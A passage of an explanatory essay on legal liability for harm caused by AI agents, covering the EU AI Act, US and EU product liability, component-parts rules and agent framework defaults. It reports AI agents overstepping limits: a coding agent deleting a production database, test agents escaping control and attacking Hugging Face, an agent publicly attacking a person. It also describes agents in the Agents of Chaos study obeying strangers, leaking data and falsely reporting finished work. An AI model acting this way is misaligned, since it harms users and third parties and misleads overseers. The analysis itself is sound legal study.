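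Assigning an employee to approve the system's actions would not meet the oversight requirement if she lacked the training to judge its output or the authority to overrule it. But the requirement would not apply to the veterinary software firm, because a coding agent that manages cloud storage isn't normally a high-risk system, even if it can delete a lot of data.

The Act also doesn't give the dog owner a right to damages. A deployer that breaches its duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, but the fine doesn't go to the people it harmed. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make compensation claims easier, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Injured people must therefore rely on national law or, where they apply, the EU's rules on defective products. In some countries, a breach of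 the Act might help them show that the deployer was at fault.

The brother with the shared folder owes none of these duties, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity. If he used the same agent to sort job applications at his shop and choose whom to interview, he would be a deployer and the use would be high-risk.

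## When is the model developer liable?

A fine under the AI Act would not compensate the dog's owner, and the veterinary software firm may have little money, so the owner might consider suing the company that trained the model. A negligence claim would be difficult, since the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce doubts that the developer of a general-purpose model is liable for uses it could not foresee.

Product liability may be easier to establish because it is mostly strict. The injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued for this rule in 1944, after a Coca-Cola bottle broke in a waitress's hand. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that he thought manufacturers could guard against hazards the public could not, and could insure against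 injuries as a cost of doing business. Those reasons fit AI companies well, but it is unsettled whether the rule covers them. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

### Is a model a product?

American product liability law covers products but not services, and for a long time most courts treated software as a service. The best-known ruling on AI, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), treated an app as a product instead. Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot on the Character.AI app. The company argued that the app was a service, a view that McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) describe as the prevailing theory of software at the time.

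In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let most of the case go ahead. She concluded that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Morrison Foerster, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). So a plaintiff may challenge how a chatbot works, including its defaults and missing safeguards (Chambers, *Product Liability and Safety*, 2026), but not the opinions it expresses.

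Character Technologies also argued that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Conway was "not prepared to hold" that they were speech, at least at that stage. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that she was wrong, and FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her analysis cursory. Their criticism is reasonable for chatbots, since people use them for the words. It would be weaker for the call to `delete_volume`, which did damage because software ran it, not because anyone read it. An agent's blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh is much closer to ordinary speech.

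For model developers, the part of the ruling about Google may matter most. Garcia alleged that Google invented and first built the model underlying the app, then supplied technology and computing power. In Florida, a component's maker is liable if a defect in the component caused the harm. It is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into a product, and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm. Conway found that the allegations against Google were enough for the claim to proceed. A developer that sells access to its model on standard terms has a better defence, because Conway relied on how closely Google had allegedly worked with the app's maker.

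Conway assumed that Garcia's allegations were true because she was deciding whether the case could proceed. On 15 July 2025, she refused to let the defendants appeal early (order cited in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability*, 2026). The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury or higher court tested her reasoning.

Courts have since disagreed about similar software. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 for designing features that harmed young users, but the judge had already thrown out the product liability claims. According to SCOCAblog, the judge reasoned that nobody can reach out and touch a social media platform. Another California court, in *Neville v. Snap*, called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the claims continue. A federal court took a position between these two, considering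 whether each feature resembled a physical product.

Twelve cases against OpenAI may clarify when a model developer is liable. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicide. A San Francisco court coordinated the cases in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In its order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the court decided only that the cases were complex and suitable to be handled together. Florida also included product liability claims when it sued OpenAI in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

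A coding agent looks more like a product than a social network does. Every customer gets the same model, the developer's employees don't tailor it to the job, and people buy it to do things that a physical machine might do. But like a service, the model usually runs on the developer's own servers under a continuing contract. That contract is one reason a business customer might not need product liability law, but the dog owner has no contract with the developer.

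### Three kinds of defect

If a court accepts that an agent is a product, the injured person still has to show what was wrong with it. American law recognises three kinds of defect.

| Kind of defect | What was wrong | An example with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | This item differed from the maker's own design | A faulty server garbles the output of a model that works properly elsewhere |
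| Design | The whole product line was unreasonably dangerous | Every copy of the model is too ready to delete things without checking |
| Warning | The maker did not disclose a danger it knew of or should have known of | The developer's tests showed frequent destructive shortcuts and its documentation left them out |

Manufacturing defects are probably rare in models, because copying a file of weights is far more reliable than making physical goods. They do happen in the systems that run the models. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that a misconfigured server had made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English questions. If such a fault garbled the name of a storage volume in a deletion command, the customer would have a simple claim, because nobody designed the model to do that.

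A warning has to be specific enough to act on, so "AI can make mistakes" would probably not be enough. The dog owner would never see a warning in the developer's documentation, but the developer could argue that it only had to warn the firm, which could act on the warning. Courts often accept that argument when a supplier sells to a knowledgeable business.

Most claims about agents will probably allege design defects, for which California has two tests. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. An ordinary user surely expects an agent told to clear out test storage to leave live records alone. But users may stop expecting this as such deletions become well known, which would make it harder to sue over an agent with a bad reputation than one with a good one. California courts also limit this test to products that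 jurors can judge from everyday experience, and few jurors have experience managing cloud storage volumes.

The other test weighs a design's risks against its benefits, considering whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. It resembles Learned Hand's calculation for the barge but applies to the product rather than anyone's conduct. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. Many other states follow the American Law Institute's 1998 summary of the law and make the plaintiff prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

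### Why a safer model is hard to prove

Nobody can demonstrate a safer design by changing a model's weights the way a plaintiff's engineer can bolt a twenty-dollar guard onto a lawnmower and show the jury that it would have stopped the blade. The plaintiff can't point to a part of the network that should have checked for live data, so they would have to propose a change to the training. Making that change could be expensive and would require the developer's data and code.

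Suppose the plaintiff gets that far and has a retrained model. The two models then have to face the same situation many times, because each will delete the volume on some runs and not on others. Let p be the share of runs in which the original model deletes it, and q the share for the retrained one. If the retraining only ever prevents deletions and never causes new ones, the chance that it would have prevented this particular loss is

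(p − q) / p

A civil court asks whether something is more likely than not, so the plaintiff can show that retraining would have prevented the deletion only if it more than halves the risk. If the original model deletes the volume in 20 runs out of 100 and the retrained model in 5, the chance that retraining would have prevented the deletion is 15/20, or 75 per cent, and she succeeds on this point. If the retrained model still deletes it in 12 runs, the chance is 8/20, or 40 per cent, and she fails, although the retrained model is plainly safer.

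The plaintiff must then show that the alternative was better overall. A model trained to pause before deleting may also pause over harmless commands, and the developer will have figures on how many coding tasks it no longer finishes. Those unfinished tasks affect thousands of customers who would never have lost data, and a jury would have to find some way to weigh their losses against the plaintiff's.

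A rival's model could be a cheaper comparison. If a competing model on sale at the time deletes the volume in 2 runs out of 100, that is good evidence that a safer design was possible, though the developer can reply that the competing model is worse at something else. The developer's own next version is less useful because federal courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later improvement to prove a defect, since allowing this might discourage companies from making improvements. California's courts do allow it in strict liability cases.

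The easiest alternative design to prove is often a change outside the model. A framework that asks for confirmation before deleting a volume is ordinary software, and an engineer can demonstrate one in an afternoon. This matters a great deal when the model developer also wrote the framework, as Anthropic did with Claude Code. If another company wrote it, the developer will argue that that company was responsible for the missing safeguard.

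### Dividing fault: *Benavides v. Tesla*

Juries have more experience with cars that partly drive themselves. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle with two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

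Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. The plaintiffs accepted that he was at fault, but argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had failed to make sure they were watching, and had given them too much confidence in it. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed a manufacturing defect claim before the trial, so the jury considered only the claims about design and warnings.

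On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla liable, assigning it 33 per cent of the fault and McGee 67 per cent. The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to roughly $243 million. Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed.

The jury held Tesla liable even though it found the careless driver twice as much at fault. A model developer should likewise not expect to escape liability because a user clicked "yes" to an agent's bad command. But its share of the fault could be much smaller than Tesla's 33 per cent, because Tesla designed the whole car, trained the software and wrote the warnings, while the developer may have supplied only one part of an agent that others configured.

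Local law determines whether a model developer with a small share of the fault pays only a small share of the damages. Suppose a court awards $500,000 over a failed agent and finds the deployer 70 per cent at fault, the cloud host 20 per cent and the model developer 10 per cent. In Florida, each defendant pays only its own percentage, so the developer would owe $50,000. Under joint and several liability, the usual rule in England, the injured person could collect the full $500,000 from any liable defendant. If the developer paid it, the developer would then have to try to recover $450,000 from the other two.

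| | Each pays its own share | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| The most the developer can have to pay at first | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| What the injured person collects if the deployer is bankrupt | $150,000 | $500,000 |

If a customer who shares fault is bankrupt, either the developer pays the customer's share of the damages, as joint liability requires, or the injured person is not fully compensated. California compromises by applying joint liability to financial losses such as medical bills but not to pain and suffering. Large model developers have more money than most of their customers, so joint liability would give plaintiffs a reason to sue them even where their fault was slight.

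### The EU's new directive

American courts are divided on whether software is a product, but the European Union has answered the question by legislation. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces one from 1985 and covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Software is a product under the directive, whether the customer installs it or uses it through the cloud. The recitals, which explain the articles, mention AI systems by name and treat their developers as manufacturers. Pure information, such as the text of an e-book, is not a product.

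Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after release. According to one recital, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This largely answers Matthias's worry about lifts that adjust themselves, at least on compensation. But manufacturers have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, and member states may choose whether to keep it. Developers will no doubt argue that nobody yet knows how to find every dangerous tendency in a model.

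**Components.** When a manufacturer builds a defective component into its product, or agrees to its inclusion, the component's maker is liable alongside the manufacturer. A model inside another company's coding agent fits this description well. The two companies are jointly and severally liable, so an injured person could claim full compensation from the model developer alone.

**Updates and modifications.** A manufacturer is usually not liable for a defect that arose after the product left its control. It cannot use that defence if the defect came from an update it supplied, or from its failure to supply one needed for safety. A model on the developer's own servers may never leave its control. Anyone else who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it becomes liable as a manufacturer. Retraining a general-purpose model so that it can adjust hospital drug pumps would probably count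 as a substantial modification, but adding a paragraph of instructions probably would not.

**Proof.** Once a claimant has shown a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence
- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm
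- the harm came from an obvious malfunction in normal use

A court must also presume a defect, or its causal link to the damage, if technical complexity makes that point excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions. They spare the claimant from having to retrain a model to prove the case, and they give the developer, which has the logs and test results, a good reason to produce them.

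**Losses.** Only human beings can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used only for professional purposes, and data used for professional purposes even in part. If an agent ruins a laptop that its owner uses for both work and games, she can claim for the laptop, but not for a file she uses partly for work. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial loss, discrimination or invasion of privacy.

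### Would the directive cover PocketOS?

PocketOS could not use the directive because it is an American company and lost its database in April 2026, before the new rules applied. A German company that lost the same data in 2027 could not use it either, because the directive compensates only individuals and does not cover business data such as these bookings. The company would have to rely on its contracts and national law. American product liability law would probably not help PocketOS much either, since it generally leaves purely financial losses between businesses to contract.

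The people affected further along would mostly fare no better. If the same accident happened in the EU with an agent sold after the directive took effect, and if the agent was defective, the results would probably be these:

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| The company's lost database | No, because it holds business data and a company owns it |
| A rental firm's lost income | No, because a company suffers it and it is purely financial |
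| The higher price a traveller pays for another car | No, because it is purely financial |
| The sister's thesis, deleted from a shared folder | Yes, if she does not use it for professional purposes |
| The dog that missed its operation | Perhaps, as private property |
| A patient's injury after an agent deletes hospital records | Yes, even though the records are business data |

The dog owner might struggle to prove causation. Deleted bookings more typically annoy customers than cause a dog's death, so the presumption about causation might not help her, and she would need evidence from the surgeon. Her best defendant might be the veterinary software firm. It deployed the coding agent, but it also manufactured the appointment software, and she could argue that software that loses its bookings is defective.

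The directive is therefore most useful to people who are least likely to have a contract with anyone in the supply chain. It does very little for businesses that lose their data, which has been the most visible kind of loss so far.

### The claims over the Hugging Face intrusion

Product liability law is hard to apply to the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents ran mostly on an unreleased prototype that OpenAI was testing for its own purposes. The EU directive, for example, exempts a manufacturer that has not placed the product on the market or put it into service. The two known lawsuits about the attack rely on other laws, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations in either.

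California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims. It claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by assuring the public that it tested models under strict control when it allegedly did not. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, as when someone blocks a public road.

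Public nuisance doesn't require a sale or a defective product, which makes it attractive here. Courts disagree about how broadly it applies. In 2017, a California appeal court accepted a public nuisance claim against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes that they knew was poisonous. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court rejected one against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. The lead paint companies lost partly because of what they had known, so Bonta has good reason to focus on what OpenAI knew.

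The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could be deceptive and destructive, removed their safeguards for testing, and then "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. OpenAI's own report supports much of this, since its staff had several warnings before the attack. That alone doesn't show that OpenAI could foresee an attack on another company, but the inference is not a large one, because OpenAI was testing the models on breaking into software.

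Some of the other allegations need careful reading. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Bonta as calling Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents", which could suggest 80 comparable attacks, but the complaint's introduction does not say how serious most of them were or how many came before July. Some were serious, if the state is right. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports an allegation that agents reached other organisations' employee records, including names, birth dates and addresses. According to the complaint, OpenAI also said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it of the attack. In its July disclosure, however, OpenAI had credited its own security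 team.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the conduct. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) adds that he seeks repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total depends on what counts as a violation. If 80 incidents each counted as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If a million people received a misleading assurance and each case counted as a violation, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. The alleged deception could therefore cost OpenAI far more than the alleged carelessness, although an order about testing would do more to protect other organisations from incidents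 like the Hugging Face hack.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the company's technical report, the independent investigation and its stronger safeguards. Those steps may persuade a judge that an order is unnecessary. The point about other labs could hurt OpenAI, because a danger that every major lab has identified is easier to foresee.

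Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit group, sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law, which forbids accessing a computer, or causing someone else to access it, "knowingly and without permission". *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents acted on their own. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

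But AB 316 does not satisfy the anti-hacking law's knowledge requirement. LASST quotes evidence that some agents' reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". When a human employee knows something, the law often treats the employer as knowing it too. No established rule does the same for software, so LASST will probably have to show what people at OpenAI knew. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that LASST alleges such knowledge.

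LASST also has to show that it was harmed itself, since it isn't the company that the agents attacked. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports LASST's argument that its staff gave up dozens of hours of other work to brief regulators and the public. That argument has some support, because in 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as an injury under the Unfair Competition Law. Hugging Face would have a much simpler case but has not joined the suit, which LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, attributed to "structural reasons."

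LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. It seeks no damages. The law already forbids such access. OpenAI admits that for a week it did not know what its agents had done, and an order limited to knowing access might not cover that failure.

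## What responsibility do the authors of agent frameworks and tools bear?

OpenAI trained the models that attacked Hugging Face and also wrote the software that ran them. Most deployers get this kind of software, called an agent framework, from somebody else. The framework's authors never see the clinics' records or the employee's request, but they have already decided much of what happens when a model's output contains a call to `delete_volume`.

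### Decisions made in advance

| What the framework authors decide | A risky choice | A safer choice |
|---|---|---|
| Which commands exist | A general command line that can do anything the user can | Narrow commands for particular jobs |
| What runs without asking | Everything | Reading runs freely, but a person confirms deletions |
| Where credentials are | In files the agent can read | In a separate program that adds them only to permitted requests |
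| What the log contains | A transcript that the agent's own commands can alter | A record that the agent cannot change |
| Whether anyone can undo a deletion | The file goes at once | The framework keeps a copy first |

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ring-0 by Default* that today's coding agents lean towards the risky choices. They searched coding agents for equivalents of 116 mechanisms from operating systems textbooks, such as memory limits and audit logs. Only 11 had a close equivalent and 65 had none, and most of the missing ones were protections. Approval prompts and sandboxes restrict an agent from outside, but within those limits, whatever the model outputs runs by default with the user's full authority, even if the idea came from a web page. Most of these verdicts are based on reading documentation and design rather than on tests, so the totals partly depend on judgement.

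OpenClaw is an open-source framework for running a personal assistant on one's own computer. An earlier version of its security documentation states that commands run on the user's machine without approval prompts unless the user tightens the settings. The developers call this default "intentional UX", meaning a deliberate part of the user experience. They assume that one trusted person runs the assistant and that prompts would mostly get in the way. But they also advise users to start with the smallest access that works and widen it later, and anyone who accepts the default does the opposite. The newer version, *Security*, describes the defaults as "conservative", but the ones it lists mostly limit who can reach the agent. It doesn't state whether commands still run without approval.

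Other developers have chosen differently. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing in which agents can freely read logs and edit files in the user's project. Riskier changes need the user's approval. So does submitting a job to run, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. NVIDIA distributes a version of OpenClaw called NemoClaw, which restricts network access and file changes from installation, according to NVIDIA's *Which Tool Automatically Configures Security Policies for a Persistent OpenClaw Deployment?* (2026). So a framework can be useful without giving the agent unrestricted access from the start.

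Defaults matter morally because most people keep them. When one large American company began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan unless they opted out, participation rose from about half to 86 per cent, as Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea reported in 2001. A framework's authors therefore choose for everyone who never changes the settings, and they can't fairly say that those users chose to go without confirmation prompts.

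Frameworks shouldn't ask permission for every action, because people stop reading the prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that some software practitioners review permission requests carefully and others approve them wholesale. A good default is to ask rarely, and only before actions that nobody can reverse.

### *Agents of Chaos*

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. Each agent had a human owner, its own virtual machine, an email account and access to a chat server. Twenty AI researchers, some as owners and some as strangers, tried to make the agents fail. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Developers have since released much stronger models.

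The paper describes eleven case studies of failure. Agents obeyed strangers, disclosed private information, used up computing resources and passed unsafe instructions to one another. Several reported finishing jobs they hadn't finished. In five other cases the agents mostly resisted, for example by refusing to help fake an email. The researchers were looking for failures and needed only one example of each, so the study is good evidence of what can go wrong but not of how often.

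In the first case, a stranger wanted an agent to keep a secret that was in its email. The agent had no command to delete a single message, so it disabled its whole email client and reported that the secret was gone, although the data was still recoverable. Later in the paper, Shapira and colleagues say the agent deleted "the owner's entire mail server", which seems too strong if the secret was still there. The case also complicates the advice to offer only narrow commands, because an agent that has a general command line but lacks the small command it needs may use a much more destructive one.

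The paper's main finding about responsibility is that agents "do not reliably behave as if they are accountable" to their owners. They tended to serve whoever had spoken most recently, urgently or forcefully. Shapira and colleagues attribute this partly to the framework, OpenClaw, which identifies the owner through text in the model's input. The model cannot verify that a message comes from that person. Ordinary software could check the sender's account and refuse to run commands for strangers. That would prevent some of the failures, but not attacks that use a stolen account or hostile instructions in a document the owner asked the agent to read.

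Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault for the lost email client but don't settle on an answer. Their candidates include the stranger, the owner who set no access controls, the model provider, and the framework developers "who gave the agent unrestricted shell access". But the researchers list unrestricted access among their own choices for the experiment. OpenClaw's developers had also warned against sharing one agent among people who don't trust each other. So whoever set up these agents deserves more of the blame for this loss than the framework's developers.

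The warning doesn't clear the developers of all responsibility, because it shows that they foresaw the danger. People will use a framework for chat applications in group chats. In the newer version, unknown senders on most channels get a pairing code and the agent doesn't process their message, which protects even users who never read the warning.

### Burgess's argument from promise theory

Mark Burgess, a computer scientist, thinks that whoever builds the software around a model is responsible for acting on the model's output. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, draws on promise theory, which he began developing about twenty years ago to describe a program for configuring computers. A promise in this theory is any signal of what a person or thing will do, so the shape of a door handle promises that it will open the door. His argument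 runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody can promise anyone's behaviour but their own.
2. An offer therefore achieves nothing until someone accepts it, and the receiver can refuse it or take only part of it.
3. So the receiver is responsible for what they accept. Burgess calls this the Downstream Principle.
4. A model offers text, and the framework around it receives that text.
5. So whoever put the framework together is responsible for acting on the text, however bad it was.

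Burgess compares this to a game of catch, in which the catcher, not the thrower, decides whether the ball gets caught. He writes that the integrator "doesn't have to" act on a model's reply. This fits the way agents work, since the call to `delete_volume` is harmless until other software runs it.

The framework's authors can reply that their software only does what the model asks and the deployer allows. This is a strong reply if the veterinary firm's engineer read about the approval prompts and turned them off, because she declined a protection that the authors had offered. It is weaker if the prompts were off when she installed the framework, since she then "allowed" the deletion only by leaving the authors' own setting unchanged.

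The reply is also stronger when the framework cannot tell what a command will do. PocketOS's agent deleted the database with an ordinary web request that named the volume by a long identifier. A framework might have detected the word "volumeDelete" in the request, but nothing in the identifier showed that the volume held live data. It is fair to hold the framework's authors responsible for letting an agent send such requests unchecked, but not for failing to know what the volume contained.

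A deeper problem with the Downstream Principle is that being free to refuse something doesn't make a person responsible for what is wrong with it. A diner chooses to eat oysters, but the restaurant is to blame if they are bad. Burgess, who thinks it matters whether people kept their promises, could answer that the restaurant broke an implied promise to serve safe food. But then the model developer's promises matter too. If the developer advertised the model as fit to manage cloud servers, it can't leave all the responsibility to the company that believed the advertisement.

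The principle also applies beyond the framework. The deployer accepted the framework, and Burgess gives "ultimate responsibility" to the agent's owner. The cloud host accepted the framework's request, and he holds the host responsible for allowing access. Applied consistently, the principle means that every person or company that could have said no bears some responsibility. This helps identify who may be responsible, but it doesn't settle how much blame each deserves. Burgess accepts that tracing responsibility will more often end in a compromise than in a single culprit, and that negligence could shift the balance.

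### What tool providers owe their customers

The cloud host is the last party able to refuse a command, and it usually knows the most about what the command will do. A framework handles the text of a request, while the host's systems record that the clinics wrote to the volume a minute ago. A safeguard at the host also protects every customer, whether the command comes from an agent, a script or an engineer. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, argues that such losses "aren't really agent failures. They're tool failures." He writes for the blog of Prisma, which sells database tools and has a commercial interest in the subject. His argument still has merit, since a Railway customer lost a volume when the same delay was missing and no agent was involved.

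**Credentials.** Offering a narrow credential isn't enough if a broad one is easier to get. In a passage quoted by The Daily WTF, a website about bad software, Crane wrote that PocketOS would never have stored its token if it had known what the token could do. The site's writer was just as surprised that the company stored a token where it did. Railway also offers a connection for AI tools that avoids the problem. According to Abdelwahab, the customer chooses which projects the tool can reach, and the tokens are short-lived and never stored on the customer's disk, where an agent could find them.

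Railway deleted volumes immediately because customers' automated programs rely on its API to carry out a command as soon as it has checked the credential. A confirmation box would stop those programs, but a delayed deletion would let them continue while the data stayed recoverable. If a volume costs $15 a month to store, keeping it for two more days costs about $1. A customer who must erase data at once, perhaps for legal reasons, could use a separate command with stricter checks.

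Delay works less well for other tools. An email service can't hold every message for two days, and it can't recall one after delivery. It could still limit how many messages an agent may send before a person reviews them, which would have helped the pet owners who received false alarms about test results.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends separating the authority to delete data from the authority to delete its backups before working on prompts or filters. Deployers can test this by trying to delete both from the agent's ordinary account, which the system should block. But they can't pass the test if the provider's design ties the two together, as Railway's did. Railway has since delayed the deletion of backups as well.

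A company that rents out storage designed its deletion command, so it owes customers a clear account of what the command does and, where the cost is low, a way to reverse it. It doesn't have to supervise its customers, because a company with thousands of them can't know which volumes each still needs.

### Code that people give away

Railway charges for its service, but many programmers publish code for free. It is easy to sympathise with the case against blaming them. They don't know who uses their work and can't recall a copy once someone has downloaded it. Users can read the code and change it. In 2014, researchers found a flaw called Heartbleed in OpenSSL, free software that protected a large share of the world's websites. The project had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. Companies worth billions had relied on it without paying, though they were much better able to check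 it.

The case for blaming a framework's authors is that giving something away doesn't excuse carelessness about an obvious danger. Someone who gives away a box of toys shouldn't include one with exposed live wiring. If a framework's authors know that ordinary users will connect it to their email and bank accounts, they can foresee harm to those users and their contacts.

An author's responsibility depends largely on how much work it would have taken to avoid the harm. Heartbleed was a mistake that reviewers missed, and finding every such mistake takes time that volunteers don't owe anyone. But framework authors have to choose default settings anyway. If a framework already has approval prompts, leaving them on for deletions is hardly more work than turning them off, so being unpaid is a poor excuse for turning them off. Volunteers can also be expected to describe known dangers honestly,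 though they don't have to maintain the code forever.

Open-source licences are usually written to exclude all responsibility. The widely used MIT licence, for example, provides software "as is" and disclaims liability for any harm from its use. Burgess thinks such terms make users responsible for safe use, except where there are serious bugs, though he admits that people often accept them with little thought. Morally, a disclaimer is fair notice to an engineer who reads and understands it, but not to the dog owner, who never accepted the licence and has probably never heard of the framework.

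The EU's new Product Liability Directive mostly exempts volunteer developers of open-source software. It does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity (Council of the EU, 2024). Contributing code doesn't count as putting a product on the market, nor does posting it in a public repository, unless the posting is itself commercial. Non-profit organisations normally qualify for the exemption too. The exemption ends if the supplier charges for the software, or takes personal data in exchange and uses it for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

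A company that builds free code into a commercial product takes on the liability that the volunteer who wrote it escapes. Suppose a company sells families an assistant that uses a volunteer's framework, and a defect in the framework deletes one family's photographs. The family can claim against the company, although the company didn't write the faulty code. Holding the company liable is sensible because it earns money from the product and could have tested the framework before selling the assistant.

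Small software companies that sell their components get more limited protection. They can agree with the manufacturer that it won't try to recover its losses from them, but the agreement can't reduce what an injured person may claim.

If a father downloads the same free framework and runs it at home, no company has built it into a product, so his family may have no claim under the directive over the framework's defect. The model developer might be the only party they could sue, and only if the model was defective too.

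### The American rule on component parts

American law has an older rule for companies whose products are built into other products. In 1996, McArthur Davis was clearing out scrap metal at a microwave oven factory in Memphis when a colleague restarted the production line and a press crushed his hand. Komatsu had made the press and fitted it with an infrared beam that, if blocked, stopped the line. Another company had laid out the line to the factory's specifications and placed a robot in the beam's path, so the line could run only with the beam switched off.

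A federal trial court found nothing wrong with the press itself and rejected his claim against Komatsu. The appeal court then asked the Supreme Court of Tennessee what state law required. In *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation, et al* (2001), that court adopted section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of American law. Under section 5, the seller of a component is liable for defects in the component itself. If the component is sound, the seller is liable only if it played a substantial part in integrating the component into the finished product and that integration made the product defective. Judge Conway applied the same rule to Google in the Character.AI case.

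The limit exists because suppliers would otherwise have to hire experts to inspect every customer's machine. The Supreme Court of Tennessee cites a case in which the buyer of a non-defective furnace left an open pit around it. The furnace's maker was not liable to the worker who fell into the pit.

A supplier takes a substantial part if, for example, it designs a component specially for the product or helps to redesign the product around that component. Only building a part to the buyer's specifications or giving technical advice is not enough. Google denied having made the Character.AI app "or any component part of it", according to ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*. Conway contrasted Google's alleged role with an earlier case in which a company had designed car seats with the carmaker and the court had not considered that enough.

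If a court treats an agent framework as a product, the rule would probably work out like this for a company that sells one to other businesses:

| What the framework company did | Is it liable for harm from the customer's product? |
|---|---|
| Sold a sound framework to a customer who turned off the prompts | Probably not |
| Sold a framework with a bug that ignored the customer's ban on deletions | Yes, if the bug caused the harm |
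| Answered the customer's technical questions | Not for that alone |
| Helped design the customer's agent and gave it unrestricted power to delete | Quite possibly, if that made the agent defective |

The customer who turns off the prompts is like the factory that ran its line with the beam off. A framework that ships with its prompts off is a harder case. An injured person would argue that the framework itself is defective, while its makers would argue that programmers want it to run commands. The rule covers only those in the business of selling or distributing components, so it probably doesn't cover a hobbyist who publishes code for free, but it may cover a company that gives code away as part of its business.

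Many people install a coding agent and start giving it tasks without building it into another product. Justia's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*, which reproduces California's instructions to juries, explains that the rule doesn't apply when a component causes injury in its intended use before anyone has integrated it into another product. For those users the agent is the finished product, so its makers would have to defend its design, including its default settings.

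## Can contracts and disclaimers move responsibility?

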